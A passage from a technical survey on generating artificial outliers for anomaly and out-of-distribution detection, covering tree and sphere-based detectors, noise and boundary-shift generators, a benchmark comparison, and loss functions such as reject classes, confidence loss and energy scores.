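| 5 | 60 Y, 50 N | 40 Y, 50 N | 0.007 |
| 7 | 60 Y, 70 N | 40 Y, 30 N | 0.008 |

The best cut is at 3, the edge of the denser cluster. A second cut at 7 splits the right side into the empty region, $3 < x_1 < 7$, which has 40 N and no Y, and a box with 40 Y and 30 N. The tree labels a box dense when it has more Y than N, which is the density-ratio rule for uniform samples applied to one box at a time.

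CLTree uses its own purity measure, based on the relative densities of the regions, instead of plain entropy, according to *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011). *FIND IT*, a later paper on clustering, explains that CLTree makes too many cuts at first, so it then prunes the tree and merges neighbouring boxes.

Each empty region is a box whose limits give a readable description of it. To generate artificial outliers, one could pick an empty box with probability proportional to its volume and draw a point uniformly inside it. One could also skip the sampling and reject every input that falls in an empty box. Both uses would extend CLTree, which Liu and colleagues designed for clustering.

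The boxes have two limitations. Their sides are parallel to the axes, so a tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. The thermostat readings from the previous section have such a boundary, because the normal pairs of temperature and setpoint form a diagonal band. Each box also restricts only a few measurements, which is a problem in high dimensions. In a balanced tree with 1,000 final boxes, about ten cuts lead to each box, so with 100 measurements, at least 90 are unrestricted in any given box. An input can have an absurd combination of values in those measurements and still land in a dense box. In the blog post *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction*, Christodoulou (2012) reports trying a reimplementation only on trivial datasets with two and five dimensions and expects it to scale poorly.

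A histogram can also map empty space. Désir and colleagues, whose method Steinbuss and Böhm describe in their survey, divide the space into cells and sample each cell in proportion to one minus its normalised count of genuine points. This works for a few measurements. But with ten measurements and ten intervals each, there are 10 billion cells, almost all of them empty, so the sampling is nearly uniform again.

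### Spherical detectors

Negative selection is modeled on the immune system, which removes immature T cells that react to the body's own cells. Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to detecting computer viruses in 1994. Their program generated random detectors and discarded any that matched a piece of the protected data. If one of the remaining detectors later matched a piece of the data, the data had changed.

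The original version works on strings of symbols. González, Dasgupta and Kozma adapted it to numerical measurements in 2002, with spheres as detectors, and used the centres of the spheres as artificial outliers for training a classifier. Steinbuss and Böhm give the algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Place the detectors at random.
2. For each detector, find the $k$ nearest genuine points and take the median of their distances.
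3. If the median is below a chosen radius $r$, the detector is too close to the data. Move it directly away from the average position of those neighbours and add one to its age. If it is already too old, replace it with a new random detector.
4. If the median is $r$ or more, set the age to zero and move the detector away from the other detectors. A detector at distance $s$ counts with weight $e^{-s^2/2r^2}$, so close ones have the most influence.
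5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

The age limit deals with detectors stuck inside a cluster. A detector exactly at the average position of its neighbours would never move, because step 3 gives it no direction.

*A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) tested a later variant by Ji and Dasgupta that doesn't move its detectors. It picks a random centre outside the existing spheres and enlarges a new sphere until it touches the normal data. It stops when about 100 random points in a row have landed in existing spheres, which counts as evidence of 99% coverage.

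The test data were network connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 competition, each with 41 fields rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Stibor and colleagues drew 20 subsets, each with 9,727 normal records and 39,256 attacks. The negative selection algorithm, at its best setting, detected 2.66% of the attacks on average, while a one-class SVM detected more than 99.7%. The algorithm had stopped after generating about 1.4 detectors on average, because its estimate showed the space as covered.

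A rough calculation shows how a single sphere can pass the coverage check and stop the algorithm. Suppose nearly all 41 fields in a record are close to 0 or 1, as in the two example records that Stibor and colleagues print. The squared difference between a uniform random number and either 0 or 1 averages $1/3$, so a random centre lies about $\sqrt{41/3} \approx 3.7$ from any such record. Two random points are only about $\sqrt{41/6} \approx 2.6$ apart, so a sphere that grows until it touches the normal data contains almost every random point, and the coverage check succeeds. But attack records also have most fields near 0 or 1, so they lie about as far from the centre as normal records do, and most of them stay outside the sphere.

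The normal records in the test were the same ones the methods had trained on, so the reported false alarm rates are too optimistic. This overlap almost guaranteed the perfect score of a simple rule that accepts only inputs within a tiny distance of a training record. It does not explain the failure of the negative selection algorithm, which failed on the attacks, and no method had seen those in training.

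It is less clear how far the criticism applies to the moving detectors of González and colleagues. They have no coverage check that could give a wrong result, and their centres serve as training points for a classifier that can generalise between them. Stibor and colleagues say it is difficult to conclude that negative selection is unsuitable for high-dimensional data in general. *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) argues that the numerical version needs examples of anomalies as well as normal data to reach high accuracy. If so, it loses its main attraction. *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) rejects the string version for detecting network intrusions on theoretical and empirical grounds.

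### Discarding badly placed points

One can also generate points without first mapping the empty regions, then discard those that fall outside them. The simplest filter measures the distance from each generated point to the nearest genuine one. A method by Neugebauer and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to genuine points and keeps a result only if it is at least $\epsilon$ away from every genuine point. It then adds noise to the kept points and filters again, so the artificial outliers gradually spread outwards.

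After this filter, the reference density is zero within $\epsilon$ of any training point. By the density-ratio identity, an ideal classifier accepts everything in that zone, so a larger $\epsilon$ makes it accept inputs farther from the training data. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the usual gap between neighbouring training points, artificial outliers will fill the gaps inside clusters. This becomes more likely as dimensions are added, because the same number of points is spread more thinly.

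Fan and colleagues, who worked on network intrusions, used a classifier as the filter. They trained it to separate genuine from artificial points, generated a new artificial point to replace each one it classified as genuine, and trained it again. They repeated this until they were replacing hardly any points.

For an ideal classifier, the filter doesn't move the boundary. Removing artificial points from the accepted region raises the proportion of genuine points there, and replacements that land outside it strengthen the evidence for rejection. The filter helps imperfect classifiers because they no longer have to handle wrongly labelled points inside the clusters, but the risk is also greatest for them. If a classifier wrongly accepts an empty region, the filter removes most of the artificial outliers that would have corrected the mistake. Filtering also makes the output unusable as a density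 estimate, because the reference distribution is no longer known.

Abe and colleagues filter in nearly the opposite direction. They train a committee of $m$ classifiers, using the existing members to select training points for each new one. Let $M$ be the sum, over the committee, of each member's outlier probability minus its normal probability. As Steinbuss and Böhm print the rule, a point is kept with probability $1 - \Phi(M/\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With four members, an artificial outlier that splits the committee evenly is kept with probability 50%. One that all four confidently classify as an outlier is kept with probability 2%, and one that all four confidently classify as normal is kept with probability 98%. Fan and colleagues would replace that last point. The right treatment depends on whether it is a hard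 outlier or a wrongly labelled normal point, and neither filter can distinguish these cases.

Davenport and colleagues proposed thinning, which spreads the artificial outliers more evenly. It repeatedly finds the two outliers that are closest together and deletes the more crowded one. Thinning and the distance filter are usually much faster than filters that retrain a classifier. Steinbuss and Böhm left the filters out of their experiments and list the interaction between filters and generators as an open question.

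### Shifting points from the edge of the data

If the most useful artificial outliers lie just outside the data, one can make them by pushing genuine points outwards. This requires finding the points on the edge and deciding which way is out. Wang and colleagues do both with the nearest neighbours:

1. For each genuine point, find its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is about $5 \log_{10} n$ for $n$ points.
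2. Draw an arrow of length 1 from each neighbour towards the point, and add up the arrows.
3. Count the arrows that do not point against the sum (those whose dot product with it is zero or more). If they make up at least 90%, the point is on the edge, and the sum points outwards.
4. Compute the average distance between edge points and their neighbours.
5. Make an artificial outlier from each edge point by moving it that distance outwards.

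In an example with four points, A is at $(0,0)$, B at $(4,0)$, C at $(0,4)$ and D at $(1,1)$. The rule gives $k = 3$, so each point has the other three as neighbours. The arrows to A from B, C and D are $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(-0.71, -0.71)$. They add up to $(-1.71, -1.71)$, and all three agree with that direction, so A is on the edge. The arrows to D nearly cancel, and only the one from A agrees with their sum.

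| Point | Sum of arrows | Arrows that agree | On the edge? | Artificial outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | (−1.71, −1.71) | 3 of 3 | yes | (−2.75, −2.75) |
| B (4, 0) | (2.66, −1.02) | 3 of 3 | yes | (7.63, −1.40) |
| C (0, 4) | (−1.02, 2.66) | 3 of 3 | yes | (−1.40, 7.63) |
| D (1, 1) | (0.07, 0.07) | 1 of 3 | no | none |

The shift is 3.89, the average of the nine distances from A, B and C to their neighbours. It is nearly as long as the sides of the triangle because the neighbours here are the whole dataset. With more data, the neighbours are closer and the shift shorter.

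All edge points move by the same distance, which works poorly when one cluster is tight and another loose. The method also does not check where a shifted point lands, so a point pushed out of one cluster may end up in another. Bánhalmi and colleagues add such a check. They count a point as on the edge if a flat surface can separate it from its nearest neighbours. They then move each interior point in a straight line through the closest edge point and a little beyond, and keep the result only if it passes the same edge test.

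### Adding noise to genuine points

A second method by Davenport and colleagues samples uniformly from balls around the genuine points, without first searching for edges. The radius of each ball is the average distance from its centre to the nearest neighbours. Many of the sampled points land inside clusters, but genuine points can outnumber them there, as with samples drawn uniformly from a box.

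Deng and Xu add scaled noise. For a point with $d$ measurements, they draw a standard normal number $z_i$ for each measurement and change measurement $i$ by

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \cdot \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of measurement $i$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first fraction gives more noise to measurements that vary more. The second has a less obvious effect. Its denominator is a sum of positive and negative numbers that sometimes comes out close to zero, and the shift is then very large. With 20 equally variable measurements and $\alpha = 2$, about half the shifts are shorter than 0.15, but about 8% are longer than 1. (If every measurement runs from 0 to 1, the longest possible distance within the data range is 4.5.) Most of the artificial outliers therefore stay near the data, and a few land far away.

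An earlier method by Steinbuss and Böhm uses uniform noise instead. A setting $\varepsilon$ controls how far each measurement may move towards its lower or upper limit. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the sampler returns the genuine points, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it draws uniformly from the whole box. Steinbuss and Böhm recommend $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With 20 measurements, a point then typically moves a distance of 0.13 to 0.26, about the same as the median for scaled noise, but no single measurement moves by more than 0.1.

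### Reference distributions fitted to the data

Hempstalk, Frank and Witten went further in 2008 and argued that the ideal reference distribution is the distribution of the normal data itself. By the density-ratio identity, the data density $p$ equals the reference density $u$ times the odds that a point is real, given equal numbers of real and artificial points. If $u$ is already a rough estimate of $p$, the classifier only has to learn a correction to it. Where the estimate is right, the classifier cannot tell real points from artificial ones, so $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ is one half, the odds are 1, and $u$ needs no correction. With a uniform reference, the classifier has to learn the whole shape of the data, with artificial points that mostly fall away from the data.

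The two clusters from the first section show what happens if one uses the classifier's verdict without multiplying by $u$. The data scatter around $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 1. A single normal distribution fitted to both clusters, with the two coordinates treated as independent, has its centre at $(0, 0)$, a variance of 5 horizontally and a variance of 1 vertically. An ideal classifier then gives these results:

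| Point | Position | $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | centre of a cluster | 0.63 |
| (0, 0) | between the clusters | 0.23 |
| (10, 0) | far to the right | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (2, 10) | far above a cluster | 0.63 |

The classifier rejects the midpoint, where the fitted distribution predicts more data than there are. It also rejects $(10, 0)$, which an ordinary classifier accepts with near certainty. But it accepts $(2, 10)$, ten standard deviations above the nearest cluster, as readily as the centre of that cluster. The fitted distribution matches the vertical spread exactly, so genuine and artificial points become rare at the same rate and their ratio stays constant. Multiplying this ratio by the fitted density $u$ solves the problem, because $u$ is about $10^{-23}$ at $(2, 10)$. A classifier trained on these artificial points therefore needs the fitted density as well as its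 own output, or some other way of closing its boundary.

Hastie and colleagues use a cruder version, column shuffling, which needs no fitted formula. It effectively resamples each measurement independently from the training set.

### The experiments of Steinbuss and Böhm

Steinbuss and Böhm compared 11 of the available generators on 16 benchmark datasets for outlier detection. The datasets have between 5 and 166 measurements, and the researchers reduced the larger ones so that each has at most 1,000 points. They rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and trained on a random 70% of the normal points, using no genuine outliers.

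They used three SVM set-ups: a two-class SVM with default settings, trained on normal points and artificial outliers; a two-class SVM with tuned settings; and a one-class SVM that used the artificial outliers only for tuning. Each generator usually produced as many artificial outliers as there were normal training points. They then tested every detector on held-out normal points, mixed first with outliers from each generator in turn and then with the genuine outliers. They ran each combination 20 times and measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

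The table gives the average MCC of detectors trained or tuned with each generator, followed by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between MCC and the number of measurements. A negative tau means performance falls as measurements are added. The last column shows how well all the detectors did when the generator supplied the test outliers, so a high number means its outliers are easy to spot.

| Generator | Mean MCC, used for training | Correlation with number of measurements | Mean MCC, used for testing |
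|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted normal distribution | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Scaled noise | 0.41 | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.28 |
| Independent resampling | 0.39 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Two measurements set to their extremes | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| Balls around genuine points | 0.37 | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Boundary shift (Wang and colleagues) | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Uniform box | 0.26 | −0.28 | 0.65 |
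| Latin hypercube | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| Uniform ball | 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian tails | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Uniform noise | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

The three uniform samplers performed almost identically and got worse as measurements were added, as the volume calculation predicts. Their outliers were easy to detect, with an average MCC above 0.6, and detectors trained on them were mediocre. In the extreme case, the Gaussian-tail method draws every measurement from outside three standard deviations of its mean, so with 20 measurements, all 20 are abnormal. Real outliers are rarely abnormal in every measurement, and the median MCC of detectors trained this way was 0.

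Steinbuss and Böhm conclude that artificial outliers are generally more useful when they are similar to genuine data. But their winning method, a fitted normal distribution, treats all measurements as independent, so its points have plausible individual values in combinations that may never occur. Independent resampling, which came third, has the same property. Both methods break relationships between measurements, which uniform samplers cannot break one at a time. A perfect fit would presumably have done badly, because a classifier would have no difference between outliers and genuine data to learn. Steinbuss and Böhm leave the question of when artificial outliers become "too similar" to future research.

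Uniform noise may have passed that point. Its outliers were almost impossible to detect, at 0.05, and training on them was nearly useless. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest either that the points lay too close to the genuine ones or that they covered the surroundings unevenly. Closeness alone does not explain the difference from scaled noise, because both methods typically shift points about equally far in 20 dimensions. Scaled noise also moves a minority of its points far away, and these may give the classifier a boundary it can learn, though the experiments did not test this.

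The boundary shift did little better than uniform sampling, even though its outliers were hard to detect. This may be because it only pushes points outwards, so it places few artificial outliers inside the overall outline of the data, where they could fill gaps or break the relationships between variables. In many dimensions, nearly every point is also on the edge in some direction, so searching for edge points excludes almost none of them.

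The average MCC was 0.38 on artificial outliers (taking the median over the generators each time) and 0.21 on genuine ones, so an evaluation that relies on artificial outliers is likely to be too optimistic. Steinbuss and Böhm attribute the gap mainly to most artificial outliers being easy to detect. Some of it may come from the proportion of outliers, which affects MCC and differed between the two tests. Genuine outliers were about as hard to detect as those from independent resampling and the boundary shift, which makes these two generators more realistic tests than a uniform box.

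The degrees of freedom in the statistical analysis imply that each average in the training column gives equal weight to artificial and genuine test outliers. Because of this gap, the 0.47 for the fitted normal distribution partly reflects how well outliers from other generators were recognised, and it should not be taken as performance on real anomalies.

The analysis of variance also measured the effect of each factor using partial omega squared, which is 0 when a factor explains none of the variation. It was 0.62 for the dataset, 0.54 for the generator and only 0.01 for the choice among the three SVM set-ups. The interaction between dataset and generator had a value of 0.45, so the best generator varies considerably from one dataset to another. Steinbuss and Böhm therefore recommend choosing a classifier first and then looking for a generator that did well with it on similar data, rather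 than simply adopting the overall winner.

More training data helped some generators but not others. The correlation between MCC and the number of points was 0.21 for the fitted distribution and 0.17 for scaled noise, but close to zero for the uniform samplers. The uniform samplers depend only on the outer limits of the data, so they gain little from more points inside those limits.

The results apply to small tables of numbers and to SVMs. Steinbuss and Böhm kept each generator at its default settings and left out two datasets with 259 and 1,555 measurements because of running time. For the same reason, they did not test neural generators, the moving spheres of González and colleagues, the boundary method of Bánhalmi and colleagues, or a method by Fan and colleagues that creates more outliers near rare values. They also omitted the histogram method and the repeated noise of Neugebauer and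 colleagues, because their inventors intended them for data with very few measurements.

### Outliers visible in only some measurements

An outlier may look normal to a detector that examines the wrong combination of measurements. Steinbuss and Böhm, in *Hiding Outliers in High-Dimensional Data Spaces*, call such a point a hidden outlier. It is normal in every subspace (a selection of measurements) of one collection, which the detector inspects, and abnormal in at least one subspace of a second collection, which the detector does not inspect.

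Suppose two measurements are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. At the 95% level, a detector that checks each measurement separately accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96, while one that checks them together accepts points within 2.45 of the centre. The point $(1.9, 1.9)$ passes both separate checks but fails the joint one, because it is 2.69 from the centre. The point $(2.2, 0)$ passes the joint check but fails the separate check on the first measurement. The accepted regions are a square and a circle, and neither contains the other. Checking all measurements together can therefore miss points that a check on fewer measurements would reject, and with 20 measurements there are more than a million subspaces to check.

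Steinbuss and Böhm give the example of a criminal who knows that a bank looks for fraud only in small groups of attributes and designs transactions that look unusual only elsewhere. Hidden outliers could also represent faults in critical infrastructure that existing monitoring would miss. To generate hidden outliers, they place candidates near genuine points, reasoning that a point that is normal in many subspaces must be close to the data. They generate the candidates with the uniform noise described above and keep those that a chosen outlier detector accepts in the first collection and rejects somewhere in the second. The poor result of uniform noise in the later comparison is less surprising because there it supplied training points without this selection.

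In *Efficient Generation of Hidden Outliers for Improved Outlier Detection*, Cribeiro-Ramallo, Arzamasov and Böhm (2024) propose BISECT, a generator that is faster than the earlier algorithm and has better theoretical guarantees. They report that adding its outliers to the training data reduced the detection error by a factor of up to three compared with the baselines. The usual improvement is smaller, but the result fits the earlier experiments, where the more useful artificial outliers had ordinary values in unusual combinations.

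## What a neural network is trained to output on artificial outliers

An artificial outlier belongs to no known class, so researchers have to choose what a neural network should output for it. They have mostly used three targets: a high probability for an extra reject class, equal probabilities for all known classes, or a high energy score. In each case, training minimises the usual classification loss on real examples plus a weighted penalty on the artificial outliers.

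### The three penalties

Suppose there are $K$ known classes and the network gives them the scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. With a reject class, the network has one more score, $f_{K+1}(x)$, and softmax runs over all $K+1$ of them. The penalty is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the reject class as the correct answer:

$$L_{\text{reject}}(x) = -\log \frac{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

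The confidence loss of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, needs no extra output. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between equal probabilities and the network's probabilities $P(k \mid x)$:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(k \mid x) - \log K$$

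This is zero when every class has probability $1/K$. In use, the system rejects an input if its highest class probability is too low.

Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the energy score, $E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$, which should be low for real data and high for outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the penalty with two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$. A real example costs $\max\{0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\}^2$ and an artificial outlier costs

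$$L_{\text{energy}}(x) = \max\{0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x)\}^2$$

For a worked example, let a three-class network give an artificial outlier the scores 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. If the network also has a reject class with a score of 2, the probability of rejection is 11% and the reject-class penalty is $-\log 0.112 = 2.19$. Without the reject class, the confidence loss is 1.30. The energy is −4.07, so with $m_{\text{out}} = -2$ the energy penalty is $2.07^2 = 4.27$. The three numbers are on different scales, but it is informative to see how each one changes with the scores:

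| Scores of the known classes | Reject-class penalty | Confidence loss | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 2.19 | 1.30 | 4.27 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 4.12 | 0 | 16.80 |

In the second row, every known class scores 3 points lower. The class probabilities stay the same, and so does the confidence loss, because it depends only on differences between the known classes' scores. The other two penalties depend on how high those scores are overall, so they nearly or completely disappear. In the third row, the scores are equal but high, which minimizes the confidence loss but raises the other two penalties above their starting values.

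### Confidence far from the artificial outliers

If the artificial outliers lie just outside the data, the network must also keep its confidence low beyond them. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a confidence loss is unlikely to achieve this. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, confidence in the outermost linear regions of a ReLU network can stay low only if two or more classes tie for the fastest-growing score. Low confidence near the data does not enforce such ties, so Vernekar and colleagues think high confidence far from the data is probably inevitable.

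A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Class A lies around −2, class B lies around 2, and there is an artificial outlier at 5. Suppose B's score exceeds A's by 4 at the centre of B, and this difference falls linearly to 0 at the outlier, where the confidence loss is therefore zero. If the line continues, the difference is −6.7 at $x = 10$, and the network assigns that point to A with 99.9% confidence, even though B is the nearer cluster. For the network to remain uncertain, the line would have to bend at 5 and stay flat, but no training point beyond 5 penalises the network if it doesn't.

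A reject class only has to outscore the other classes on an outlier, not tie with them. Suppose its score is 4 below B's at the centre of B and 4 above it at the outlier, with A's score lower still. If that line continues, the reject class leads by 17 at $x = 10$ and gets practically all the probability. The growth that makes an ordinary network overconfident therefore makes this one reject confidently. Vernekar and colleagues recommend a reject class based on this intuition. The energy penalty also requires an outlier only to pass a threshold, so it might extrapolate in a similar way, but they did not test it.

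The experiments used two classes in the plane, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$. Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as out-of-distribution. The networks had two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units. The test outliers were drawn uniformly from a box spanning −50 to 50 on both axes, excluding the two clusters.

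When the training outliers were close to the clusters, the confidence-loss network was highly confident about many distant test points, while the reject-class network classified the test outliers as outliers. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions gave similar results. Sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, also gave similar results, although fewer points got high confidence. When the training outliers also covered the whole box, both networks worked and neither was clearly better. This second test doesn't measure performance outside the box, where the extrapolation problem remains. Vernekar and colleagues present the results as plots without error rates.

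Images have a bounded range of pixel values, so the argument about infinity doesn't apply to them directly. Vernekar and colleagues reply that high confidence only requires one score to be sufficiently larger than the rest, which can happen at a finite distance. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence for this. It compares a reject-class network with a confidence-loss network on small greyscale images. One of the OOD test sets consists of random points on a sphere around the origin, whose radius is the largest distance of any in-distribution image from the origin.

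| Training images | OOD inputs | Ordinary network | Confidence loss | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | sphere | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Digits (MNIST) | sphere | 0.8% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Digits 0–4 | sphere | 1.0% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Digits 0–4 | digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

The table gives FPR95, so lower is better. On the sphere, the confidence loss did worse than using no artificial outliers, as one would expect if the network extrapolates badly. The reject class did much better there but had no advantage on unfamiliar digits. But the two networks also used different generators for their artificial outliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target.

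There is also evidence against the reject class. According to Vernekar and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tried one and found it worse than the confidence loss. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the generated outliers in that experiment did not cover the data's whole boundary. They also note that experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used a large collection of natural images as outliers, favoured the confidence loss. Vernekar and colleagues still recommend the reject class, but offer no guarantee for it. A reject class closes the boundary only if it has the highest output in every region that extends to infinity. The network may assign a direction without artificial outliers to a known class, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions to cover.

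### A guarantee from explicit density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtain a guarantee by changing the architecture. They add two density models to the network, one for real data and one for outliers, and let these determine how much weight the network's own probabilities get:

$$\hat P(k \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{net}}(k \mid x)\,\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

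Here $\lambda$ is the assumed number of outliers per real input. The output is close to the network's own where the real-data density is much larger than the outlier density, and about $1/K$ for every class where it is much smaller. This changes the confidence but not the ranking of the classes.

Each density is a mixture of Gaussians, that is, a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions:

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-d(x,\mu_j)^2 / 2\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2 / 2\theta_l^2}$$

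The distance $d$ can be any metric. The theorem requires positive weights, $\lambda > 0$, and every outlier width $\theta_l$ to be larger than every real-data width $\sigma_j$. Far from all the data, the wider functions then decay more slowly, so the outlier density dominates the real-data density in every direction. How the network extrapolates there does not matter, because its output is multiplied by a ratio of densities that goes to zero.

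The theorem also gives an explicit distance. For an input $z$, let $x^*$ be the nearest training example. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belong to the real-data component whose centre is nearest to $z$ relative to its width, and let $\nu$, $\theta$ and $\beta$ belong to the outlier component that contributes least at $z$. Write $\Delta = \theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1$. Then no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$ if

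$$d(z, x^*) \ge d(x^*, \mu) + d(\mu, \nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \theta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_j \alpha_j}{\beta}\right)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is small enough for the logarithm to be positive. (The paper prints the last term without the factor 2, but the algebra in its proof requires it.)

The two clusters at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ show the effect. Here $\hat p_{\text{in}}$ is the true density of the clusters, $\hat p_{\text{out}}$ is a single Gaussian centred at the origin with a standard deviation of 5, and $\lambda = 1$.

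| Point | Position | Classifier alone | With density models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | between the clusters | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| (2, 0) | centre of B | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| (10, 0) | far behind B | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.50 |
| (2, 10) | far above B | 0.9997 | 0.50 |

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the last two terms of the bound add up to 4.0. An input therefore has a confidence of at most 55% if its distance from the nearest training example exceeds that example's distance from the cluster centre by at least 4.0. The actual confidence directly behind B falls to 55% at 3.25 units from the centre, so the bound is only slightly conservative here.

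Meinke and Hein trained the network and both Gaussian mixtures together by maximum likelihood, with 100 components in each mixture. They used the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset for outliers. They chose Gaussian mixtures because nobody could control how more powerful density models behave far from the data.

A corollary bounds the model's confidence over a ball of inputs. Around each of 200 random noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest ball in which the corollary guarantees that their model gives no class more than 1.1 times the uniform probability. They then searched each ball for the input with the highest confidence. For a network trained with the confidence loss on the same photographs, they found an input in every ball with higher confidence than the median real image, but they found none for their own model.

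On ordinary benchmarks, the combined model did not detect outliers better than the confidence loss alone. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs from other classes, as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.953 for the confidence loss alone and 0.873 for an ordinary network. Classification error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. On 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the model's confidence was below 11%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess over ten classes. The guarantee applies to inputs far from the training data, so it doesn't help with an unfamiliar image that lies where the real-data density is high. There the combined model's output is close to the network's.

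### What an ideal network would learn

The formula of Meinke and Hein is also what the confidence loss alone would produce in an ideal network. In effect, the confidence loss treats an artificial outlier as an example with a random label. Around a point $x$, a share $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ of the training points have genuine labels and the rest have random ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the best possible output is the average of the two:

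$$P(k \mid x) = P(\text{real} \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, \text{real}) + \frac{1 - P(\text{real} \mid x)}{K}$$

With the true densities, this is the same as the combined model, so the loss has the right optimum wherever artificial outliers can occur, including far from the data. A finite ReLU network cannot reproduce that optimum at arbitrary distances, and training on a limited sample of outliers near the data does little to bring its output closer to the optimum farther away.

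Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the ideal outputs for the other two targets as well. The ideal reject class has the probability $1 - P(\text{real} \mid x)$, as the density-ratio identity implies. For the energy penalty, the ideal network satisfies

$$-E(x) = P(\text{real} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

which increases steadily with $P(\text{real} \mid x)$. Two scores that rank all inputs in the same order have the same AUROC and the same FPR95 on any data. An ideal energy score and an ideal reject class are therefore interchangeable as detectors, and both are equivalent to a plain two-class classifier that separates real points from artificial ones. (The energy penalty also leaves the class probabilities alone, since the network can shift all scores by the same amount.)

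The outputs allow three different acceptance scores, where $c(x)$ is the highest of the class probabilities $P(k \mid x, \text{real})$:

| Score | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ | reject-class output, or energy |
| $s_2$ | $P(\text{real} \mid x)\,c(x)$ | highest known-class probability, after training with a reject class |
| $s_3$ | $P(\text{real} \mid x)\,[c(x) - 1/K] + 1/K$ | highest class probability, after training with the confidence loss |

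If real inputs and outliers at test time come from the same distributions as in training, $s_1$ is optimal. The other two scores also depend on the classifier's certainty, so they reject ambiguous inputs too. The effect is strongest for $s_3$. At the midpoint between clusters A and B, $c(x)$ is one half, so $s_3$ is one half regardless of $P(\text{real} \mid x)$. An ordinary ambiguous point then gets the same score as a point where no real data occur.

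Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with one-euro coins, which have the same design on one side in every country and a national design on the other. Suppose the task is to name the country, half of the training photographs show the common side, and the artificial outliers are photographs of poker chips. Given a photograph of the common side, an ideal classifier assigns every country a probability of $1/K$. The confidence loss trains the network to give the same output for a poker chip, so even an ideal network's output cannot distinguish the two. Its AUROC would be 0.75, and accepting 95% of the coins would mean accepting all the chips. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ separate coins from chips easily.

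### Comparing the targets in practice

These equivalences hold for ideal networks, but Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real ones may approach the ideal extremely slowly. They therefore trained the same type of network with each target, using real photographs as outliers. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10. The training outliers came from OpenImages, a varied collection of nearly nine million photographs, in the first three columns of results, and from 80 Million Tiny Images in the last.

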